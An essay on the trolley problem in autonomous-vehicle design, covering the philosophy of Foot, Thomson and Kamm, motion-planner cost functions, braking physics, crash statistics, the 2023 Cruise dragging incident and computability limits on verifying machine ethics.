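# The trolley problem in the design of autonomous vehicles: what computation cannot decide and which assumptions fill the gap

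## The trolley problem, the driving software and the design task

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least within set conditions. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has offered taxi rides with nobody at the wheel since 2020, at first in Phoenix, Arizona. As of late 2025, no vehicle could drive itself on every road and in all weathers. An AV, like any car, can get into a dilemma case, a situation in which every manoeuvre open to it puts someone at serious risk. A human driver reacts on the spot and isn't expected to have a considered policy, but an AV's makers settle its reaction beforehand, even if only by letting the car brake as it always does. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued since the mid-2010s over how the makers should settle it, and over how much of the answer a computer can work out. They take many of their terms from the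 trolley problem, a puzzle about trams.

### The driver, the bystander and the man on the footbridge

The trolley problem began as an aside in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, an essay by the British philosopher Foot (1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared this driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The real culprit is unknown, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet most people say at once that the driver should steer towards the one man, and are appalled at the judge. Lillehammer stresses in *The Trolley Problem* (2023) that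 the problem comes from comparing the two cases, not from the tram case alone.

One old answer is the doctrine of double effect, from Catholic moral theology. It holds that a person pursuing something good may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect, even if it would be wrong to intend that harm as a means or an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the traditional conditions: the act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must not intend the harm, the harm must not be the means to the good result, and the good must be weighty enough to justify the harm. The tram driver meets these conditions because the one man's death does nothing to rescue the five, but the judge does not because his plan works only if the innocent man dies. Foot distinguished the two by imagining that the victim survives. If the man on the track found a foothold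 in the tunnel wall, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar, but a judge whose victim proved hard to hang would have to kill him some other way.

Foot had once found this conclusive but came to favor a different explanation. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will send lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. Making the gas seems wrong even though nobody intends the sixth patient's death. Foot therefore distinguished negative duties, which are duties not to harm people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter; for example, a parent may not commit murder to feed starving children. The tram driver faces a conflict between negative duties only, since he will injure either five people or one, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge and the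 hospital, however, would have to injure someone in order to help others.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the problem, found a case that this answer does not fit. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) described a trolley whose brakes fail and whose driver faints, while a bystander stands next to a switch that would send it down a side track, where it would kill one workman. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, so under Foot's ranking of duties, he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought it permissible for him to throw it. In a companion case, the agent stands on a footbridge over the track, next to a man heavy enough to stop the trolley, and could save the five by pushing him off. Everyone Thomson asked said that the push would be wrong. A 2007 study cited in *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) found the same split among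 the general public, with about 90 per cent of respondents accepting throwing the switch and about 10 per cent accepting the push.

Thomson's explanation of why the bystander may turn the trolley but may not push the man has two parts. The bystander takes a threat that will kill somebody whatever he does and makes it fall on fewer people. Turning a trolley also does not in itself infringe anyone's rights, whereas toppling a man off a bridge infringes his even if he lands unhurt. Thomson conceded that she did not find it clear why morality should exempt acts that meet these two conditions. She rejected the explanation that pushing uses the man as a tool while the workman on the side track is merely in the way. She tested it with a case in which the side track bends round to rejoin the main line, so that only the workman's body keeps the trolley from reaching the five from the other side. The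 bystander then needs the workman to be there, but Thomson could not believe that an extra piece of track makes a major moral difference.

In 2008 Thomson withdrew her verdict on the bystander. *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm, 2013) reconstructs her argument, in which the bystander can also turn the trolley onto a second side track, where he himself is standing. Thomson's premise is that someone who wants to do a good deed and can bear the loss himself may not impose it on another person. Morality does not require the bystander to give up his own life, and few people would, but he may not sacrifice the workman instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* compares sacrificing the workman to stealing a wallet to give to charity. Thomson held that turning the trolley is also wrong in the original case, where the bystander cannot sacrifice himself. *Thomson's Trolley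 Switch* (Shaver, 2011) notes that if she was right, no puzzle remains, because turning the trolley is as wrong as pushing the man.

Several philosophers disagree, including Kamm, who thinks the bystander may turn the trolley, and William FitzPatrick, who defends the same view in Lillehammer's collection by appeal to reasonable norms for sharing risk in public places. The step from three options back to two seems the weakest in the argument, because a bystander who cannot take the harm himself is not shifting onto someone else a harm he could have borne.

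Thomson's reversal matters less for cars than it first appears, because she withdrew the bystander's permission to redirect the trolley but not the driver's. Her 2008 paper describes a motorist whose brakes fail with five people ahead, and who can steer right and kill one person or left and kill himself. If he lets go of the wheel, she wrote, he "runs the five down and kills them". Hölzer treats her change of mind as a step towards rejecting redirection of a vehicle as an option, but that follows only if an AV resembles the bystander, and software that is already steering a moving car looks much more like the driver.

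There are limits to what even a trolley driver may do to reduce the number of deaths. Kamm imagines a driver who can stop the trolley by pressing a button that drops a man from a bridge into its path, or by setting off a bomb that kills somebody standing nearby, and judges both impermissible. A carmaker also has a relationship with its passengers, whereas the bystander in the trolley problem has no special duty to anyone on the tracks. The double-effect entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further question of whether people who drive accept a risk that a pedestrian on the pavement has not accepted.

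### From tracks to roads

Kamm came close to the subject in 1996 with an imaginary self-driving ambulance whose makers must decide in advance whether it will ever run into pedestrians to reach the hospital sooner. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm 2023) traces the idea from there. In their book *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen asked, with driverless trains in mind, whether trolley cases could be "one of the first frontiers for artificial morality". Patrick Lin wrote in 2015, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on self-driving cars, that the thought experiment might now occur in the real world. Newspapers picked up the theme that year, and a group of psychologists and behavioural economists began to poll the public on it, most famously through a website called the Moral Machine. By 2016 Noah Goodall, and separately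 Nyholm with Jilles Smids, had argued that self-driving car crashes are less like trolley cases than they seem, partly because trolley cases have certain outcomes, unlike events on a road.

### What the software does

An AV repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras record images, lidar measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses, and satellite positioning and a stored map fix the vehicle's location. The software then classifies what the sensors detect, grouping the raw signals into objects and labelling each one, for example as a pedestrian, cyclist or lorry, with some degree of confidence. Next it predicts where each object may be over the next few seconds, often as several possible movements with a probability for each. The motion planner, another part of the software, generates candidate paths with a speed at every point, scores them and picks one. A controller turns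 the chosen path into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The cycle then starts again with new data, so the vehicle responds to an emergency through a series of small corrections, even if they look like one decision from outside.

The score comes from a cost function, a formula that gives each possible path a number so that the planner can take the lowest. A very simple one might be:

cost = w₁ × expected harm + w₂ × rule-breaking + w₃ × discomfort + w₄ × delay

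Expected harm is the probability of each injury times its severity, added up over the people affected. The weights, w₁ to w₄, set how much each consideration counts relative to the others. They determine whether the car waits behind a parked van or pulls out round it on an ordinary trip, and they can also determine who gets hurt in a dilemma case.

Somebody chose those numbers, and the choice applies in dilemma cases even if nobody was thinking of them at the time. A formula contains a moral judgement whether it counts injuries to passengers and pedestrians equally or differently. This is an embedded assumption, meaning a judgement about people, harm or fairness that the system acts on whether or not anyone stated it. The default manoeuvre, which is what the vehicle does when no special rule applies (usually braking hard in its lane), can contain one too. Some developers train a single neural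 network to go from sensor data to a path, with no written formula in between. The training examples and rewards then determine how harms are weighed, which is harder for an outsider to inspect.

Planning is also only one part of the system, and Hölzer uses this point to criticise writers who expect to program the outcome of a crash deliberately. According to Hölzer, current systems cannot reliably recognise a person's age, gender or social status, and they sometimes miscount people. A planner therefore has to work with estimates, whereas Foot could stipulate five men and one man.

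An automated driving system is designed to drive safely within an operational design domain (ODD), a set of conditions such as road types, speed limits and weather. Until January 2026 Mercedes-Benz offered a system that drove by itself only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 40 miles an hour (64 km/h). Waymo's taxis drive on city streets, but only in certain areas. The domain largely determines which dilemmas can arise. For example, a car in a motorway traffic jam will seldom meet a pedestrian. Hölzer uses the term "ODD fallacy" for the belief that a car that copes in one environment will cope equally well in others. There is the same reason to doubt that an emergency rule made for one domain will work in another.

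### What "solving a dilemma by computation" can mean

People who disagree about whether a computer can solve a dilemma case are often talking about different jobs. In an invented case that shows the difference, a pedestrian steps out in front of an AV. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 60 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian at reduced speed. If it swerves, it will miss the pedestrian but has a 20 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist with greater force. On a scale from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (dead), the pedestrian's injury would rate 0.5 and the cyclist's 0.9.

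*Predicting the outcomes* means estimating those probabilities and describing the likely injuries. Sensor data, physics and crash records can inform the forecast, and its calibration does not depend on anyone's ethical views.

*Applying a given value standard* means working out what follows in this case from a rule that defines which outcomes or actions are better, and by how much. If the rule is to minimise expected harm, the car swerves, because the expected harm is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for braking and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for swerving. If the rule is never to redirect the danger onto an uninvolved person, meaning someone who was in no danger until the vehicle changed course, the car brakes. A computer can easily follow either rule in a case this small.

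*Finding the right standard* means choosing between the two rules, and that choice cannot be settled by forecasts, however precise. The calculation already depends on such choices. Rating injuries from 0 to 1 puts a shattered leg and a death on the same scale, and multiplying by probability lets a large chance of a moderate injury outweigh a small chance of a fatal one. Hölzer says any meaningful legislation has to address both how to weigh unequal injuries and the moral significance of probabilities. Testing these systems against ethical requirements would take a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, and Hölzer concludes that nobody has found one.

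The trolley problem is useful here because it isolates the question of what standard should decide between outcomes. Every outcome is known, so nothing has to be forecast, and the arithmetic is reduced to five against one. Foot, Thomson and Kamm gave different answers to that question, and Thomson changed hers over time. After half a century of disagreement, designers have no settled answer to look up, though this does not rule out that some procedure could find a standard or that a machine could help in the search.

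### The design task

Whoever specifies an AV's behaviour must decide, before the vehicle goes on the road, what it will do when every available manoeuvre endangers someone, and must be able to justify that decision afterwards. The designer, or a regulator checking the designer's work, first establishes whether the vehicle will face such choices within its ODD, then asks what formal limits mathematics places on any procedure for making them. Next, they need a value standard exact enough to use in a calculation. People's judgements are one possible source, and existing law sets standards of its own. Engineers then have to write the result into the motion planner and test whether the estimates of probability and severity are good enough to apply it. Finally, someone has to consider the effect across the whole fleet, because thousands of vehicles may run the same cost function, and a preference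 too slight to notice in one vehicle can determine which road users bear the risk across all of them.

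## Establishing whether the vehicle will face such choices

A dilemma case requires that the vehicle can no longer avoid putting someone at serious risk, but that its software can still influence who that is. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that these two conditions often occur together. If the vehicle breaks down, a crash may be unavoidable, but one fault tends to bring others, so the software has probably also lost the ability to choose a path. Sylvester and Raff (2018) similarly argue in *What About Applied Fairness?* that a car with failed brakes or steering might be unable to perform the right manoeuvre even if an oracle supplied it.

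Himmelreich doubts that the trolley comparison holds even when the car is working properly and a pedestrian suddenly steps out. At low speed there is time to choose, but the harms are unequal, because the pedestrian might die while a passenger whose car turns into a wall might only be injured. At a speed that would kill the passenger too, the car is probably going too fast to avoid the pedestrian. The low-speed argument shows only that the case is an untidy thought experiment. A designer must still decide whether the passenger should risk injury to spare the pedestrian's life. The high-speed argument depends on a question of physics that Himmelreich leaves open.

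### Stopping, steering and grip

An AV travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, stops in 13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 12 m if it responds without delay. If a person steps out 10 m ahead, the car hits them at √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 10) ≈ 5.8 m/s, or about 21 km/h. If the software and brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers 7 m before it starts to slow, and hits the person at about 43 km/h. That difference can be fatal. In research cited in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (Davnall, 2019), a pedestrian's risk of dying at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

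The car might steer round the person instead, but steering uses grip that braking needs. Davnall explains that the patch of a rolling tyre that touches the road is momentarily at rest against it, and surfaces at rest grip each other better than surfaces that slide. The patch can transmit only a limited force before it starts to slide. Braking and turning share this limit because the car pushes against the road only through its tyres. A car that is already braking as hard as it can will skid if it also turns, so it has to ease off the brakes to steer.

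The more sharply the car turns, the less it can brake. The braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and gentle steering reduces braking only slightly. In the example, a car that accelerates sideways at 2.5 m/s² can still brake at 7.6 m/s². It draws level with the person 1.2 m to one side, travelling at 23 km/h instead of the 21 km/h it would reach by braking in a straight line. For a car 1.8 m wide, that is just enough to miss somebody standing still in the middle of its path. These figures overstate what swerving can achieve, because they assume perfect grip, instant steering and a car that can slide sideways without first turning its nose. With a half-second delay, even a car that used all its grip for steering would have moved only about 20 cm sideways by the time it reached the person.

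On the same generous assumptions, a car at 50 km/h needs 12 m to stop but only about 7.6 m to steer around an obstacle. Between those distances it cannot stop in time but can still swerve, and if another person is standing in its new path, it faces a dilemma case. The car crosses that stretch in a third of a second. At 100 km/h the stretch runs from about 48 m down to 15 m, and the car takes more than a second to cross it. Himmelreich's tension between control and unavoidability therefore exists on city streets but weakens as speed rises, the opposite of what he expected. These figures do not show whether steering would be wise at the higher speed.

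### How often it happens

People in the industry tend to dismiss the whole subject. In August 2026 the French motoring site Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported that David Twohig, formerly of Waymo, considers the dilemma a myth. In his view, an AV could in theory always prevent the accident. The site added a sceptical "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

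For that theory to hold, an AV would have to drive slowly enough to stop for anything that might emerge. If a child could run out from behind a van 5 m ahead, a car with the half-second delay used above would have to pass every parked van at 21 km/h or less. Caution also does little against other people's mistakes. Nyholm and Jilles Smids imagine a lorry that leaves its lane and heads straight for an AV with five passengers, whose only escape is a pavement where an elderly man is walking. Real AVs also hit people who appear suddenly. In *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, Defant (2026) lists among recent failures a Waymo that struck a child in January 2026. According to Waymo, the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before contact.

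Dilemma cases could still be extremely rare. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* quotes Samuel Schwartz's observation that people drive perhaps 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so even one case per 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year. That rate is a supposition, and crash records are a poor source for a better one because they usually describe the manoeuvre a driver made and what the vehicle hit. To identify a conflict between swerving and braking, an investigator would also need to know who was in the path the driver did not take and how badly a collision would have hurt them. AV operators are better placed to count such conflicts because their vehicles log detected objects and candidate paths.

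The fleets have made crashes rarer. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, gives Waymo's own figures for more than 220 million miles: 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have on the same roads, 93 per cent fewer pedestrian injuries and 84 per cent fewer cyclist crashes. Slotkin adds that peer-reviewed analyses reached similar conclusions. Waymo's researchers published one of them, covering 56.7 million miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. In July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *3,1 fois moins d'accidents* that the American insurers' road-safety institute had found 68 per cent fewer crashes for the taxis than for human drivers.

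In January, Zipper (2026) wrote in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody knew the answer. That now looks too cautious for injuries, but deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Defant puts the American average for 2024 at 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have had only two or three deaths over Waymo's entire distance.

The same problem of small numbers is much worse for dilemma cases. At Schwartz's supposed rate, the expected number in 220 million miles is about 0.02. Even if an operator searched all those miles and found none, the usual 95 per cent confidence limit would rule out only rates above about one per 73 million miles. At that rate, there would still be more than 160,000 cases a year worldwide. No fleet has yet driven far enough to show that such dilemmas do not occur.

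Sylvester and Raff argue that if AVs cut deaths by 90 per cent, they also cut trolley cases by 90 per cent, and that waiting for a solution would cost lives. The point about waiting is persuasive, but the point about trolley cases assumes that dilemmas have the same causes as other fatal crashes. AVs remove driver errors such as drinking and texting, but pedestrians will still make mistakes. Himmelreich, despite his doubts, does not rely on rarity either. A rare situation will eventually occur if enough cars drive for long enough, and the software will do something when it does.

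### What a trolley case leaves out

Nyholm and Smids's *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) identifies three ways in which programming a car for crashes differs from deciding what to do about a trolley. Many people decide how to program the car, and they do so in advance. They also bear legal and moral responsibility for the decision, which teachers of the trolley problem usually ask students to ignore. Finally, they have to deal with risks instead of certainties.

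Designers decide in advance, so, as Davnall points out, they don't get the leniency that the law shows a driver in an emergency. This makes their task more demanding. Responsibility for the danger also complicates it. The people on Foot's tracks are equally innocent, but a pedestrian or driver may have caused the danger by behaving recklessly. Nyholm reports that Kamm and Antti Kauppinen both think it may be fair for such a person to bear more of the risk.

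Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the comparison against four objections, the first being that trolley cases will not happen. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument and replies that it would not matter. The ideal gas law assumes particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. No real gas is made of such particles, but the law still helps physicists understand real gases. Keeling argues that a simplified case can similarly reveal which features of an action make it right or wrong.

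Keeling's own example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An AV can brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving them. Keeling thinks the AV is permitted to brake, and concludes that avoiding harm cannot be the only thing that matters.

The analogy with gases supports this negative use of trolley cases better than a positive one. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law, but nobody can measure how far a verdict on an imaginary crash departs from the right verdict on a real one. A counterexample does not need that measurement. If ramming the motorcyclist is not required, a planner that simply minimises expected harm has the wrong value standard, and it will apply that standard on every trip, even if it never meets a skidding motorcycle.

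On responsibility, Keeling replies that further morally relevant facts do not cancel the ones that trolley cases bring out. If killing is worse than letting die, it remains worse when one of the people involved is at fault. That is correct, but a standard drawn from trolley cases alone would not account for fault, and Keeling accepts that these cases cannot supply the whole answer.

The objection about uncertainty goes deeper. Nyholm and Smids hold that reasoning about risks is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of risky choice. The world may be in any of several states ω₁, ω₂ and so on, and each possible action would lead to some outcome xᵢ in state ωᵢ. Software that follows the most familiar rule picks the action with the highest value of

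Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

where cr(ωᵢ) is the probability it assigns to that state, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of the outcome. Keeling uses trolley cases only to work out u, which somebody has to settle whether or not the outcomes are certain. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, also think the objection weak, because a philosopher can easily write a trolley case in which the switch has only an 80 per cent chance of working.

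Davnall does not think risk and outcome can be separated so neatly, and borrows an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. A city that builds a stadium accepts a small chance that a worker will die. It would be odd to describe this as trading a life for some football matches. The builders and their unions argue about how much to spend on safety, and whether the project is acceptable depends partly on that amount.

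Keeling is right that a planner needs values for outcomes, but the rule for combining them with probabilities is a moral choice too. Someone might want to cap the risk that an AV may impose on any uninvolved person, however large the benefit to others. Cases whose outcomes are known for sure cannot test such a cap. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024) argues that the debate about dilemmas sets the probability of a collision to one and discusses only its severity.

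### One decision or thousands

A trolley case also involves a single decision, whereas an AV makes a long series of them. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff 2018) models this process as a partially observable Markov decision process. The software cannot observe the true state of the world, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It acts, receives new sensor readings and a reward or penalty, and updates the belief. In training, it looks for the policy, a rule for choosing actions based on beliefs, that will produce the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. By the time a collision becomes unavoidable, earlier choices of speed and position have determined which options remain. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Nyholm quotes, makes a related complaint about trolley cases in general, that the real moral issue is often how anyone let the situation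 arise.

Roff is right about the sequence, but developers still need a value standard to set the rewards, as she acknowledges. A system of this kind learns from many repetitions, including many mistakes (one research team let a drone crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate), and its developers must tell it what counts as success. Roff concludes that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help."

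Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing over how much of an AV's training data to devote to unavoidable crashes. One wants none, because the car will hardly ever face such crashes and the extra training could make it worse at ordinary driving. The other thinks the car must do the right thing even in rare cases. Even if both accept the lesson many people take from the trolley problem, that it is better to save more lives, the first programmer may still be right. A car trained without those crashes may occasionally veer into the larger of two groups but still save more people overall.

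Training AVs to handle dilemmas could increase total deaths if it made ordinary driving slightly more dangerous. Sylvester and Raff put the deaths that human drivers cause at roughly a million a year. If AVs replaced all those drivers and killed a tenth as many people, they would cause 100,000 deaths a year. Suppose there were also 1,000 dilemma cases a year and special training saved one life in each. A 1 per cent rise in deaths from ordinary driving would cancel the entire gain. This trade-off is not inevitable, because a developer whose motion planner has a written cost function can add an emergency rule without retraining the rest of the software, and can test whether the rule makes ordinary driving worse. But Basl and Behrends are right that a designer has to judge the rule by its effect on all the driving the car will do.

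Some philosophers have proposed algorithms that would take a description of a crash and return the permitted manoeuvres. Keeling, who concedes the most on this subject, accepts as decisive the objection that real cars cannot follow them, since the cars may not know how many people are involved and engineers mostly train networks instead of writing rules. He therefore separates a procedure for deciding from an account of what makes a decision right. A utilitarian, for example, can think that only welfare matters without recommending that people calculate it before every act. Keeling thinks trolley cases should inform the people who design the car but need not appear in its code.

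One candidate is a principle of Kamm's that allows killing one person when the death results from the same event that saves a larger number of people, but not when the death is merely a means of saving them. It would let an autonomous vehicle turn away from a group and hit one person, but not use that person as a buffer.

This concession goes slightly too far. Uncertainty about the number of people rules out only algorithms that need an exact count. Others can use estimates, and planners that score paths with a formula exist. Falling back on design principles also postpones a difficulty, because engineers still have to turn Kamm's principle into numbers or training examples.

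The last objection is political. Himmelreich argues that because people disagree about morality, society needs a compromise that most of its members can accept rather than a philosopher's verdict. Keeling replies that public acceptance is necessary but not sufficient, because a majority might endorse something immoral, and that laws against murder and theft rest partly on moral arguments and still have public support. This reply defeats the claim that moral argument is irrelevant, but it leaves open who should decide when moral arguments conflict, which is Himmelreich's main concern.

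### Braking as the default manoeuvre

Many engineers would skip these choices and have the car brake. Davnall quotes Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer, who said in 2016 that the answer is almost always "slam on the brakes". She goes further and argues that, if no other vehicle is involved, braking in a straight line is always the least risky response for a properly maintained car that cannot avoid hitting something.

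Grip alone does not establish this, because the gentle swerve in the example above reduces braking very little, but Davnall has other reasons. A car that swerves near the limit of its grip may skid or spin and then strike something with its side, which protects its occupants poorly. She cites figures in which impacts at 30 mph (48 km/h) killed the driver in 3 per cent of frontal collisions and 25 per cent of side collisions. Other people also expect a car to brake in its lane, so they have a better chance of getting out of the way if it does.

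Davnall's best argument is that the software can seldom gather enough information, in the second or less available, to show with confidence that swerving would be better than braking. The car's sensors view a crowd from the side and may miss people standing behind others. A group of children might jump back onto the pavement just as the car swerves towards it. The verge might hide a ditch. The argument does not cover a lorry that crosses into the AV's lane, because braking will not stop the lorry, so Davnall limits her conclusion to single-vehicle accidents.

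In December 2025 Hölzer recommended a policy that AVs brake by default in every crash scenario until they can manage the uncertainties of evasive action. In Hölzer's view, a vehicle may legitimately swerve only if it can reliably estimate the additional risk and show that the risk is acceptable. A UN regulation on lane-keeping systems already sets strict conditions of this kind. Hölzer adds that trolley-like situations on the road would mostly result from somebody breaking the law, and thinks it questionable to weigh the lives of people who obeyed the rules against the lives of those who caused the danger. According to the article's disclosure, Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, but the views are personal. A simple default suits a manufacturer because it is easier to build and to defend in court, but the argument does not depend on that.

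The recommendation is a sound starting point, but it does not avoid the moral question, because reducing uncertainty is different from reducing harm. In the invented case of the pedestrian and the cyclist, swerving had the lower expected harm. A designer who chooses to brake there either distrusts the estimates or thinks it is worse to endanger an uninvolved person. Both reasons are respectable, but the second is a value judgment, and programming a car to always brake builds in that judgment even if nobody writes it down.

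A default can also rest on a factual assumption. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath for about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). The software had registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and its default after a side impact was to get out of traffic. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

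Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another one. The rule assumes that the danger comes from other traffic and that nobody is under the car. Cruise's designers could write such a rule for ordinary collisions, and leave the car without a reliable way to recognise exceptions, without ever deciding that clear lanes mattered more than an injured pedestrian.

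Staying put also relies on assumptions, such as that someone will be free to answer when a car requests help. When a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated the junctions as four-way stops, and some sent a remote team requests for confirmation before going on. Slotkin reports that the requests came in faster than the team could clear them, so cars stood at dark junctions with their hazard lights on while human drivers drove around them. Nobody was hurt.

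## Finding the formal limits of moral computation

Some critics think that mathematical limits on computation prevent a computer from making moral decisions reliably, however good its sensors and forecasts are. They rely on the ideas of undecidability and intractability from computer science. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. A problem is intractable if an algorithm can solve it in principle, but the time or memory required becomes impractical as the problem grows.

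### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever, usually because of a loop that never ends. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such algorithm. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives a short version of the proof.

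Suppose such an algorithm, H, exists. A programmer could then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H returns yes, D enters an endless loop. If H returns no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if H says it won't and runs forever if H says it will. H is wrong either way, so nobody can write such an algorithm.

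Running the program and waiting does not solve this problem, because a program still running after a week might stop the next day or never. Turing's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, and many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, a program with no loops always stops.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what a program does. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. The proof starts with a program Q that has the property and assumes that a program that never produces any output lacks it. (If such a program has the property, the proof uses a Q that lacks it.) To find out whether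 some program M stops on an input, one can write a new program that first runs M on that input and then, if M finishes, behaves like Q. The new program has the property exactly when M stops, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem.

*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) proves these limits without the odd trick of feeding a program to itself. It starts from the fact that no algorithm can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution. An ordinary program that tries one set of whole numbers after another will stop only if there is a solution, so no algorithm can tell for every such program whether it will stop.

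### Four trolleys

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler write about autonomous weapons but use trolley cases to make their argument. In their first case, a trolley is heading for a group of children, and someone at the junction can divert it towards some workmen, who would be severely injured. Neither choice is absolutely right, though one may be the lesser evil.

In the second case the switch already points to an empty track. A notorious villainess stands beside it, ready to send the trolley towards the workmen, and the agent is too far away to stop her except by shooting her. At that moment she is deciding to give up evil, so the shot would injure her needlessly. In the third case she is pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted in place. The agent doesn't know this and would again shoot her needlessly.

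In the fourth case, a robot has all the information. The villainess, apparently reformed, is now an engineer who has written the software for a new automatic switch. She delivers it in person and hands over the source code. The robot must determine whether any input, such as a particular date or sequence of signals, would make the software send a trolley onto a track where people are working. If so, the robot must keep her in custody. If not, it must eventually release her and let her install the software. One choice is clearly right and the code determines which, but no algorithm can find it for every program she might deliver.

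Englert and colleagues prove this by turning the robot's task into the question of whether a program ever executes a given instruction, here the one that endangers the workmen. Suppose a test could always answer that question. To find out whether a program B stops on an input y, someone could write switch software that receives a string of n signals and simulates the first n steps of B on y. The software executes the dangerous instruction if B stops within n steps and ends harmlessly otherwise. If B stops at step 5,000, a string of 5,000 signals will trigger the instruction, but if B never stops, no string will. Testing whether the software ever executes the instruction would therefore show whether B stops on y. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the test cannot exist.

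The proof still holds if the engineer also promises that her software runs in linear time, meaning that its running time grows at most in proportion to the length of the input. The switch software in the proof already runs in linear time, since it simulates only n steps for n signals. Linear time rules out endless loops, so the robot can check any single input by running the software and waiting for it to finish. But the robot cannot check every input this way, because a string of signals can be of any length and the set of inputs is therefore infinite.

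The fourth case contains no moral difficulty, because everyone agrees what the robot should do if the code is dangerous and what it should do if the code is safe. The robot fails only at predicting what the code will do. The case also allows only custody or release, whereas a real railway could refuse to install software that came without evidence of its safety. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar rule for autonomous machines, under which manufacturers would have to supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. They also concede that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial, because the theorem concerns the worst case.

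### A robot that does the opposite

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) describe the switch-software problem as "somewhat special" and give a more general result in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*. They ask whether an observer who can read a robot's program and watch it work can always tell whether the robot will obey a given legal or ethical rule. Their robots sense, plan and act in a repeating cycle, as an AV does, and always produce an action in finite time. Rice's theorem was not designed for programs of this kind, so they prove two theorems of their own.

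The first argument assumes that robots have unlimited memory. Suppose a robot obeys the rule while simulating some other program in the background, 100 steps per cycle. If the simulated program ever stops, the robot switches to a mode that sometimes breaks the rule. Anyone who could tell whether this robot will always obey could also tell whether the simulated program will ever stop.

The second theorem allows for limited memory and does not use the halting problem. The observer has a module that predicts whether an instruction one robot is about to send to another will comply with the rule. The rule must be non-trivial, which here means that in at least one exceptional situation, such as a trolley case, a robot could send one instruction that complies ("go left") and another that does not ("go right"). A programmer then builds the module into a robot, which uses it to predict its own behaviour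 and does the opposite. Any deterministic module fails in this way, however it works.

The theorem rests on generous assumptions: robots can read one another's programs and internal states, programmers may freely combine parts of different programs, and the module must always return yes or no, never "don't know". If memory is limited, the theorem covers only modules small enough to run on a robot, because a car cannot do the opposite of what a module predicts if it has no room to run that module. A regulator's computer can be far larger than a car's, so it could run modules that the theorem does not cover.

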